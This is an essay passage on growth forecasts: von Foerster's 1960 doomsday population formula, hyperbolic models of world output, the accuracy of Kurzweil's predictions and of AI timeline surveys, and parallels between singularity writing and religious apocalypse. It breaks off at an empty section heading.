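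Many scientists objected to the prediction, and letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Marvin Shinbrot of Stanford wrote that if the article had any effect, it would be among fools, according to Observador's *Especialista da Universidade de Harvard prevê que o fim do mundo aconteça* (2024). Stuart Umpleby's list of the exchange, in *Papers on World Population*, includes the forecasters' reply of April 1962, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", so they knew they were accused of blurring the distinction between the two.

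The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that von Foerster wrote the replies to the critics alone. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and never broke character in public. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, even he mistook the joke for an attack and wrote a withering answer, which he had to revise in a hurry when he learned of his mistake.

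The critics were right that a population cannot be infinite, but their objection applies only to the last stretch of the curve. It was no reason to expect the formula to be wrong in 1975 or 1990, when its forecasts were not far off.

### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

The table sets the formula, calculated for the start of each year, against United Nations estimates in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
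|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the real population was larger than the formula implied. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported in the same journal that population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". In the 1970s and 1980s the formula came closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the forecast date. By the figures above, the formula caught up with the real population at almost exactly that point, then rose far above it.

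Commentators disagree by decades about when the departure began, mostly because they measure different things, so more than one date can be right. The growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports, when the formula gave only 1.5. By 1980 the formula gave 2.1 per cent and the real rate was about 1.8. Population had been above the formula's figure, so it fell below only after another decade and a half of slower growth. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the late 1970s, while MacEachern, quoted in the Nigerian Tribune's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), says the accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

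Anyone who tracked only the size of the population would have thought the forecast was succeeding for thirty years after the process behind it had changed. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies population, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

### Why the curve broke

World population reached one billion around 1800, two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. The first of those doublings took about 127 years, the second 47 and the third 48. If growth had followed a hyperbola, the third would have taken half as long as the second.

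Population growth had sped up mainly because fewer children died, and that could not continue indefinitely. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev points out that child mortality can't fall much further once it is low, and that human fertility has a biological limit. Few countries have ever sustained natural growth much above 4 per cent a year, but the formula required that rate of the whole world from about 2002. Even if nobody had chosen to have fewer children, growth would have had to fall behind the formula roughly a quarter of a century before the forecast date.

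People did choose to have fewer children, and the break came earlier. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Ediev remarks that humanity already had a built-in peoplo-stat, since surveys almost everywhere find that people want about two children. MacEachern suspects that von Foerster may have been betting on something like this, at least if women were free to decide.

The feedback may still have been real. Ediev thinks the long fit may reflect a process in which more people produce more knowledge, the knowledge improves survival, and more people live to add to it. A forecaster can have the right mechanism and still get a worthless date, because the date depends on the mechanism working at full strength under conditions nobody has yet observed.

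*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from a more general equation for growth with positive feedback by keeping only the first and largest effect of the feedback. This approximation is accurate only while the feedback is weak, but the feedback is strongest near the singularity. The population would still become infinite if the neglected terms were restored, because they make growth even faster. Even the general equation has no limit on how quickly people can have children.

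### What a good fit supports

After the forecast failed, other researchers refitted the curve and got different dates. Yakovenko's version for 1700 to 2000 reaches infinity in 2030. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) gives 2037, and puts the start of population's departure from the curve at around 1950. Johansen and Sornette got 2052, give or take ten years, from a formula that adds oscillations to the basic curve. They also fitted the basic formula to data up to 2000 with the date set to 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each version fitted decently, with the exponent k changing to 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. So the 5.5-year margin in the 1960 paper measured only how precisely the data determined the date if the formula was exactly right.

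Yakovenko plots 1/N against the date, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line heading for zero and makes any departure from it easy to see. The points lie very nearly on the line from about 1800 to 2000, then bend upwards, away from zero. He replaces the line with a curve that bends in the same way. The curve reaches its minimum in 2030, which puts the population peak in that year, at 8.23 billion. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

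This repeats the old mistake in a milder form. By 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion, above the maximum his curve reaches four years later, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. His curve is also symmetrical, so it falls back to 5.8 billion by 2062, which would require the world's population to shrink by an average of about 1.1 per cent a year. Japan's ageing population currently loses 0.77 per cent a year through the excess of deaths over births.

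The economist Javier Birchenall used the same Japanese figure in a commentary in *Science* for the anniversary. He calculated that if Japan's decline were a universal law, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. He thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but mistook a passing phase of demographic history for a timeless law, and that people who now panic about depopulation make the same error with birth rates. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung, he also says that current progress in AI may be real and important but won't necessarily accelerate for ever.

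That criticism is fair, but it also applies to someone who expects growth to stay at its recent steady rate, because they are treating a pattern from one period as permanent.

The 1960 fit supported a forecast for the next few decades. The real population stayed within about 12 per cent of the formula for thirty-odd years, about half the time left until the forecast date. The fit could not support the date itself, which depended on how growth would behave at rates and population sizes outside the data. Any curve that matched the hyperbola until 1960 and bent afterwards would have fitted the data equally well.

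### The same feedback in world output

Von Foerster counted people, but the feedback he described works through what people produce. For most of history the two grew together, because when better tools raised the harvest, more children survived, until income per head was back near subsistence. Suppose that population N is proportional to the level of technology A, so that N = cA. Suppose also that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Then dA/dt = gAN, where g is a constant, and substituting for N gives dA/dt = gcA². This is von Foerster's equation with technology in place of people, so in this model technology also becomes infinite at a finite date.

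Johansen and Sornette found that the trends in world output and world population both led to a singularity around 2052. But nobody measured world output in the Middle Ages, and researchers estimate it largely by multiplying the population by an assumed income close to subsistence. The two series are therefore nearly proportional for the earlier centuries, which makes their agreement less impressive.

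In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modeled long-term growth as a series of steady exponential modes, each much faster than the last, rather than a single accelerating curve. The world economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years under hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and every six to fifteen years under industry, depending on how one fits the curve. Farming was therefore about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry 60 to 150 times as fast as farming. Each mode grew the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over. If the pattern continues, another mode should arrive within about a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

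Hanson rightly said that the evidence suggested this only weakly, because the pattern rests on two transitions. His approach also has a different weakness from von Foerster's. An exponential has no date in it, so the timing of the next mode depends entirely on how many doublings the earlier ones lasted. But his approach doesn't need anything to become infinite, and it can accommodate a sudden change like the one Yakovenko finds around 1693. Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700 and describes the world economy as having entered a "growth spiral" after it.

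David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve in 2020 but added chance to it. Von Foerster's model treats a plague or a war as a deviation from a fixed path, with no effect on what follows, whereas in Roodman's model random shocks occur continuously and each one changes the path of later growth. The model therefore produces a range of possible futures. When he fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, the median date for infinite output was 2047. He did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limited natural resources, and that the world economy may be much less stable over the long run than a century of steady growth suggests.

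The randomness in Roodman's model means its dates reflect the uncertainty better than a margin of 5.5 years does. It also makes the model harder to refute, since any slowdown can be put down to bad luck. World output growth has shown no lasting acceleration since about 1960, and on a model like this the only explanation for those sixty years is a long run of unfavourable shocks.

### Did the loop break, and could AI restore it?

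The blogger Scott Alexander offered a better explanation in an April 2019 essay, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also carried. He called it very speculative and credited most of the good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. He started with the time the world economy takes to double. This doubling time fell for thousands of years, along a line that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century, but stopped falling around 1960.

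Alexander answers that the loop depended on births. More output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventions, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer led to extra people. Machines such as tractors partly filled the gap by replacing workers, but they couldn't invent anything, so they added to output without adding to the supply of ideas. In the equations above, N stops rising with A. If N is constant, dA/dt = gAN gives ordinary exponential growth, which is roughly what the world has had since.

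This explanation fits the timing well, since population and output left their curves at about the same time and for a connected reason. It is weaker on the distant past. Alexander treats the Industrial Revolution as a continuation of the old trend in total output, with the main change being that growth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Yakovenko and Hanson both see a break at that point. If they are right, there was no single long trend for the 1960s to interrupt, although the feedback may still have been real.

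A bigger problem is that the number of researchers kept growing after 1960. Rich countries have put a rising share of their people into research since then, as Alexander acknowledges, yet economic growth has not accelerated. The most likely explanation, which Alexander also allows for, is that discoveries get harder to make, much as Allen and Greaves argued about the brain. If so, the old feedback would have been weakening even if births had not fallen.

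In this argument, AI could replace the missing children. If machines can do research, money can again buy researchers, and more output pays for more machines, whose inventions raise output further. Alexander adds that the machines need not be much cleverer than people, as long as one can keep buying more of them. His version is therefore more modest than Good's intelligence explosion, which needs each machine to design a better one. Whether AI is already speeding up its own development in this way is a separate question. So is whether the acceleration shows up in economic statistics, for which the economist William Nordhaus has devised tests.

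Restoring the loop would not guarantee a date, because that also depends on the exponent. If machine researchers multiply in step with technology and discoveries get no harder, the exponent is 2, as in von Foerster's equation. If each discovery is harder than the last, the exponent is lower. If the difficulty rises fast enough, the exponent drops to 1 or below, and growth is exponential or slower, with no date, even if machines do all the research. Data from before 1960 can't show how hard the discoveries of the 2030s will be.

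Human populations can't grow much faster than 4 per cent a year, and that limit alone would have stopped von Foerster's curve by the early 2000s. The growth of machine researchers is also limited, by how quickly people and other machines can build chip factories and power stations, but nobody knows how fast it could be. If the stock of machine researchers could double every year, the economy might change more in a decade than it had in the previous two centuries, without approaching infinity. If it could double only every fifteen years, growth under the restored loop would be hard to tell from the growth we already have.

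## How accurate have dated forecasts been?

Von Foerster's formula gave a single date, so it could be tested only once. Kurzweil has made hundreds of dated predictions, and those for 2009 and 2019 can now be checked. He judged 86 per cent of his 2009 predictions correct. Volunteers who graded the same book judged 42 per cent or less correct for 2009, and only 24 per cent for 2019.

### Kurzweil's score for himself

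In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His accuracy figure of 86 per cent combines the first two groups.

He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next couple of years. He defended the category by arguing that the book gave decades, not exact years, and that his critics thought him wrong by decades or centuries.

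Kurzweil's earlier assessment of his own predictions was even more favourable. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. The number of predictions counted in the book evidently varies with the assessor.

### The volunteers' grades

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. He recruited volunteers to grade them from the forum LessWrong and a Reddit page for futurology. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and marked them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

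The nine volunteers made 531 assessments, rating the statement true or weakly true in 42 per cent of them and false or weakly false in 46 per cent. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and another only ten, but giving each grader equal weight hardly changed the result. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly. Its members could choose which statements to grade, which makes their result a little less reliable.

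Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers making about 3,000 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares as 12 per cent true, 12 weakly true, 10 undecided, 15 weakly false and 52 false.

| Predictions for | Grader | Statements | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
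|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The volunteers may have been biased too. One reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that graders might not know how far the latest technology had spread, which would lower the score unfairly, while Kurzweil might think it more widespread than it was. The same reader suggested showing graders Kurzweil's defence of each prediction to see how many changed their minds, which would have been a good test. The volunteers' figures are probably somewhat low, but unfamiliarity with new technology seems unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points.

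### How the rules change the score

Armstrong gave the graders their instructions in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. He allowed two years' grace, so a prediction for 2009 could come true as late as 2011. Graders had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood a sentence to mean, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. They were not to give vague predictions the benefit of the doubt or mark down trivial ones.

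Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network, and later marked this essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer. He also counted each processing core as a computer, noting that new chips had two, four or eight. Few readers in 1999 would have thought of a printer as something on or around their bodies, and under Armstrong's rules a prediction is judged by how readers at the time would have understood it.

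Splitting a prediction into separate statements can raise or lower Kurzweil's score. He wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two statements, and one of his graders marked the first false and the second true. That gives Kurzweil half marks for a forecast whose only interesting part failed. But all 34 volunteers agreed that five of the 2019 statements were false, and all five were about virtual reality and simulated touch. Counting them as one mistaken idea would have taken off one mark instead of five.

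Kurzweil also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he wrote his defence, IBM was building such a machine for 2012, nearly eight times as fast as the fastest then running. A critic called the prediction "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both were describing the same gap, because a speed that doubles every year takes three years to grow eightfold. The prediction would fail even with Armstrong's grace period, but someone who had planned around it in 1999 would still have been roughly right about the direction and size of the change.

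The percentages are therefore less informative than they look, and nobody knows what score an ordinary guesser would have achieved. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance because the statements were so specific, but when readers asked how he knew, he admitted that there was no decent way to establish a base rate. Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* grades several well-known futurists more strictly and gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. A reader who gave Kurzweil credit only when every part of a prediction held up put him at 10 to 20 per cent. Kurzweil may well be better than most futurists.

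His successes also aren't independent of one another. Four of the first eight predictions on his list are that people would mainly use portable computers, that these would be lighter and thinner, that most would have no moving parts, and that most would have no keyboards. Cheaper and smaller electronics made all four likely, so getting them right is closer to one success than four.

Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, and in how people would wear their computers. One of Armstrong's readers thought Kurzweil's software predictions were much better, including those on speech recognition and machine translation, though many came true only just before 2019. Some readers suggested that he is right about what will happen but ten years early, while others thought he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. A forecast made in 1999 for 2029 should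 come true in 2039 if the first group is right, and in 2059 if the second is. Armstrong doubted that any constant correction would work. Two of the predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in 2020 because of a pandemic, which forecasts based on technology trends don't take into account.

### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

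A common explanation of singularity dates is that the forecasters don't want to die. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her male colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk she plotted the dates they had publicly predicted for this against the years in which they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for every one of them. She never wrote up the talk or kept the data.

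Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, turned the observation into a law. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime, and the law is that most favourable predictions about technology fall before it. In half of the singularity forecasts that Kelly and a researcher could find, the event came before the forecaster would turn 100. That is short of "most", even with a generous lifespan. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so his forecast fits the law with Kelly's lifespan but not with Maes's.

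Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the claim on a much larger collection of predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to one year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, he and Sotala subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive around the time of their own death, as the strong form of the claim holds, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero.

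The looser claim that people expect AI within their lifetimes does no better. Another count from the same collection used each person's first dated prediction and assumed that everyone lives to 80. By that count, 19 of 46 people expected to live to see human-level AI.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test on an edited version of the data. If people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old should predict it in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

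AI Impacts says the law might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, because those could save a person's life and human-level AI alone could not. I find this distinction weaker than it looks, because Maes's colleagues expected the first superhuman machine to work out uploading at once. But nobody has tested the law on singularity dates using data that still exist. The lost plot and Kelly's half give some support to the accusation of wishful thinking, but the only large sample gives none.

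But Armstrong and Sotala did find that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away, which is close enough to matter but far enough off that the predictor would not soon be proved wrong. They also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and that both resembled 15 earlier predictions that had already failed.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", so Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. They accepted the correction, which doesn't affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI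 as capable as people in all areas, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people outside the field.

Forecasters have also predicted much the same wait for AI over the decades. AI Impacts (2015) found a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a prediction and the number of years it gave until AI. If forecasters as a group had kept predicting the same date, the wait would have shrunk by a year every year. Kurzweil, to his credit, has kept to 2029.

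AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who often gave dates about ten years later. People who expect an early date have more reason to announce it, so a collection of public predictions makes experts as a group seem to expect earlier dates than they do.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Every failed prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's collection was too early, because a forecast that puts human-level AI too late cannot be shown wrong until the AI arrives. Until then, a reader who judges by the record alone will conclude that AI forecasters are always over-optimistic.

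One way around this is to ask about intermediate steps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly puts the same questions to a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on questions that have been settled. One question is about a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, and it stood at 1.5 hours when the institute asked in spring 2026.

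The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians.

| | End of 2026 | Year the figure reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in about eight months is a little more than one doubling, and reaching 8 hours takes a little more than another doubling. At the pace the experts expected for the rest of 2026, models would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027, yet the median expert said 2030. The public's answer implies that progress will nearly stop at the end of the year. Some respondents may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the two medians together may not match any one person's answers. Still, I suspect that many people extrapolate a trend for a few months and then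 fall back on a feeling about how fast the world changes, which Kurzweil has complained about for decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI may pass such tests long before it changes much else. But the finding does show an expert panel underestimating progress, an error that could not appear in the older collections of forecasts. Sceptics of the trend curves have made the same error, as Modis did with his ceiling on Internet use.

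Surveys also have wording problems. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes a question that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected a different outcome had no way to say so.

### Where the forecasts for 2029 stand

Kurzweil still forecasts 2029, about two decades earlier than the panels. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI will exist before 2100, on a demanding definition that requires it to outdo all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar median of 2047 from superforecasters. These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. With an 80 per cent chance of that, and an even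 chance that it would happen before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent.

Forecasters who follow the field day to day have changed their minds repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters from 2023 to 2026. In 2023 and 2024, they generally moved their dates earlier. In 2025 only one did, and the general movement was towards later dates. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. According to the post, a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Forecasters who reverse direction together twice in three years are probably reacting to the same few product launches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

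The AI Futures Project, which derives its dates from an explicit model, reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that they had moved slightly earlier by August. The model's first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. That could happen years before AGI as the panel defines it. Much of the gap between forecasters who say "soon" and those who say 2050 comes from dating different milestones like these, so both could turn out to be right.

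### From gadgets to a single event

Kurzweil offers his record on portable computers as a reason to believe his forecast of human-level AI for 2029, and it is some evidence. He saw that computing would become cheap, small and connected when many people did not, and his software forecasts, which are the most similar to the 2029 one, seem to have been among his better ones. But the share of his forecasts that proved right fell from 42 per cent at ten years to 24 per cent at twenty, and he first gave the 2029 date thirty years ahead.

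Accuracy also depends on the kind of task. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts deserve trust, and found that experts do well on repeated problems with quick feedback and badly on unique ones without it. They also separated progress by grind from progress by insight. Thousands of engineers improving chips make fairly steady progress on average, so a curve can predict the result. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, takes insight, and nobody tries to predict the year it will happen. Kurzweil's best predictions are about grind. His date for human-level AI added a decade for software, and his critics disputed whether that decade was grind or insight.

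In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. In a film that Kurzweil made, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He says that he would then lose the bet, but that his picture of the future would still be the one that was "essentially correct", because Kapor's doubts implied that success would take centuries. That is a fair argument against Kapor, but a pass in 2033 would not show that Kurzweil's method was better than a hunch or a different model that gave 2033, because the event will happen only once and many methods will have come within four years of it.

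## In what ways does the singularity resemble religious teaching about the end of history?

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is about whether a computer will pass a test, but much of what he expects later is harder to check. He thinks people will stop dying and the universe will eventually become conscious, and scholars of religion have compared him to the writers of ancient apocalypses for these predictions. Some parts of the comparison hold up much better than others, and several fit only Kurzweil or only Vinge.

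### This world and the world to come

An apocalypse, from the Greek for "unveiling", is a text that reveals God's plan for ending this world and starting a better one. The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, argued that early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism had three main elements. Believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books about robotics and AI, which rely on the authority of science instead of scripture. In a 2010 book with the same title, he added a fourth element, the division of the universe into good and evil.

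The two ages appear in both religious and singularity writing. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, quotes the ancient Jewish text 1 Enoch, in which "the first heaven shall depart and pass away, and a new heaven shall appear". Vinge wrote that after the singularity "a new reality rules". Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau point, said in a blurb on Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* that Kurzweil's claims, if true, would mean "the end of the world as we know it, and the beginning of utopia".

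Alienation is harder to find in Kurzweil. Apocalyptic writers lived under Greek and Roman rule and believed that evil was winning. Kurzweil thinks the present is going well and will soon go much better, and his new age grows out of the current one. Geraci can answer that frustration with the body and with death is also alienation, but that definition would include nearly everyone who doesn't want to die.

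The singularity resembles religious teaching even less in its treatment of good and evil. In the apocalypses, the end comes when good defeats evil. Vinge thought the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of separate minds that can exchange only a little information.

### The date

In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with three best-selling American evangelical writers. The closest match is Hal Lindsey, who wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) with Carole Carlson. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that "this generation will not pass away until all these things take place". Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel, and concluded that the end could come "within 40 years or so of 1948". When Kurzweil published his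 full argument for 2045, in 2005, his date was also forty years away.

Like Kurzweil, Lindsey defended his forecast by appealing to the past. He thought people should judge any source of predictions by its record, and argued that the Bible deserved trust about the end of history because its prophecies about Jesus had come true in detail.

Many Christians reject this kind of calculation. In the same chapter of Matthew, Jesus says nobody knows the day or the hour. Rick Warren, another of Cole-Turner's three, paraphrases Jesus as saying the details of his return are "none of your business". So predicting a date for the singularity resembles one strand of Christian teaching, which other Christians have criticised for centuries.

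Cole-Turner also found that Lindsey and Kurzweil both divide the future into stages that they claim to know in advance.

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that it has begun | The founding of Israel | Ever faster progress in computing |
| Turning point | The rapture, then Christ's return seven years later | The singularity |
| Long middle stage | Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years | Intelligence spreads through the universe |
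| Final state | A new heaven and a new earth | A conscious universe, which may create others |
| Cause | God | Human technology, then superhuman intelligence |

The resemblance sometimes extends to details. Kurzweil discusses the futurist John Smart's suggestion that advanced civilisations might fill their region of space with intelligence and then leave for a new universe they have made, an idea that reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture.

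But Lindsey's date depends on what one verse means by "generation", while Kurzweil's depends on the price of computing, which anyone can look up, and on assumptions that readers can change.

### The event

Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise and the living would change "in the twinkling of an eye". Vinge expected the singularity to do away with all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, much as Paul wrote elsewhere that the day of the Lord would come like a thief in the night.

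This feature fits Vinge much better than Kurzweil, who defines the singularity as a period and draws a curve on which no point is special.

Vinge's event also has no divine agent behind it. He argued that if the singularity can happen, competition will make it happen, because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country that banned it would only let someone else get there first. Evidence about how well treaties and bans work could challenge this argument. Vinge also thought people could influence what follows, because they choose the starting conditions.

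For Lindsey, people play almost no part in the end of history. But Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference from Kurzweil, because in Kurzweil's account people also lose the leading role once superhuman intelligence takes over. And Rob Bell, the third evangelical writer, believes God wants human partners in transforming the world.

### New bodies and an end to death

Paul wrote that "this mortal must put on immortality". Lindsey promised readers that "Our eternal bodies will not be subject to aging, or pain, or decay". Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that after the singularity "Our mortality will be in our own hands".

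In his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the body to repair tissue and reverse ageing. He also compares the mind to a picture file, which looks the same on any disk that holds it. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025), the philosopher Anna Sarosiek describes this vision as "a secular eschatology". She objects that life gets its meaning from the fact that it ends, which, if it is sound, is also an objection to eternal life in heaven.

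The Christian promise of eternal life depends on a judgement. In Catholic teaching, God gives people back their own bodies, glorified, and hell is a real possibility. Kurzweil's immortality involves no moral test, and it normally leaves out people who died before the technology arrived. The physicist Frank Tipler is an exception, since he expects the computers of the far future to bring back everyone who has ever lived.

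Vinge thought a mind that lived forever would either never grow and eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, or keep growing until it had so little in common with the original person that it would be unclear who had survived. The Christian promise of eternal life avoids this difficulty by having God preserve each person.

### The people who understand

In Mark's Gospel, Jesus tells his followers they have received the secret of the kingdom of God, while outsiders hear only parables. Vinge similarly wrote of the singularity that in the 1950s "there were very few who saw it". In his *Singularitarian Principles*, the young Yudkowsky called people who work to bring about the singularity its partisans, and said he was working to save everyone.

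But Kurzweil and Vinge don't make belief a condition of salvation. A sceptic who is alive in 2045 would gain as much as Kurzweil. There is a hint of salvation by merit in a heading from the 2024 book, which Sarosiek quotes: "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030". Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to your remaining life for every year you live. Diligence here means looking after your health well enough to be alive when the medicine arrives.

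In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) asks "who gets to be saved", because she expects the rich to get the technologies of escape while today's AI systems reproduce existing inequalities. Vinge had a related worry in 1993, when one of his informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individual intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Both fears are about an unfair distribution, which a government could try to correct with taxes or subsidies. In Lindsey's account, however, people can do little about who goes up in the rapture except decide whether to believe.

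### A history that is going somewhere

Kurzweil believes that history has a direction. "Humanity's millennia-long march toward the Singularity has become a sprint," he writes in his 2024 book, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*. In 2005 he called a universe saturated with intelligence "the destiny of the universe". Similarly, in the Book of Revelation, God is the beginning and the end of everything, and says, "Behold, I make all things new."

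Kurzweil also expects a god, but at the end of history. *ray kurzweil is evidence for* (2014) reproduces a passage from his 2005 book in which he says that we need a new religion, because the old ones mainly existed to rationalise death. Asked whether it would have a God, he answers, "Not yet, but there will be". He means the universe after intelligence has filled it and it has woken up. Vinge was drawn to a similar idea and ended his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's line that God is what mind becomes once it is too large for us to understand.

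Cole-Turner contrasts Kurzweil's god with the God of the evangelical writers, who is there at the start and brings history to the end he intended. Kurzweil's god is as much a product of history as its cause, which reminds Cole-Turner of the twentieth-century philosophers Alfred North Whitehead and Charles Hartshorne, who also held that God develops. So if the early stages of Kurzweil's account go wrong, nobody is there to correct them.

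### The version in which everyone dies

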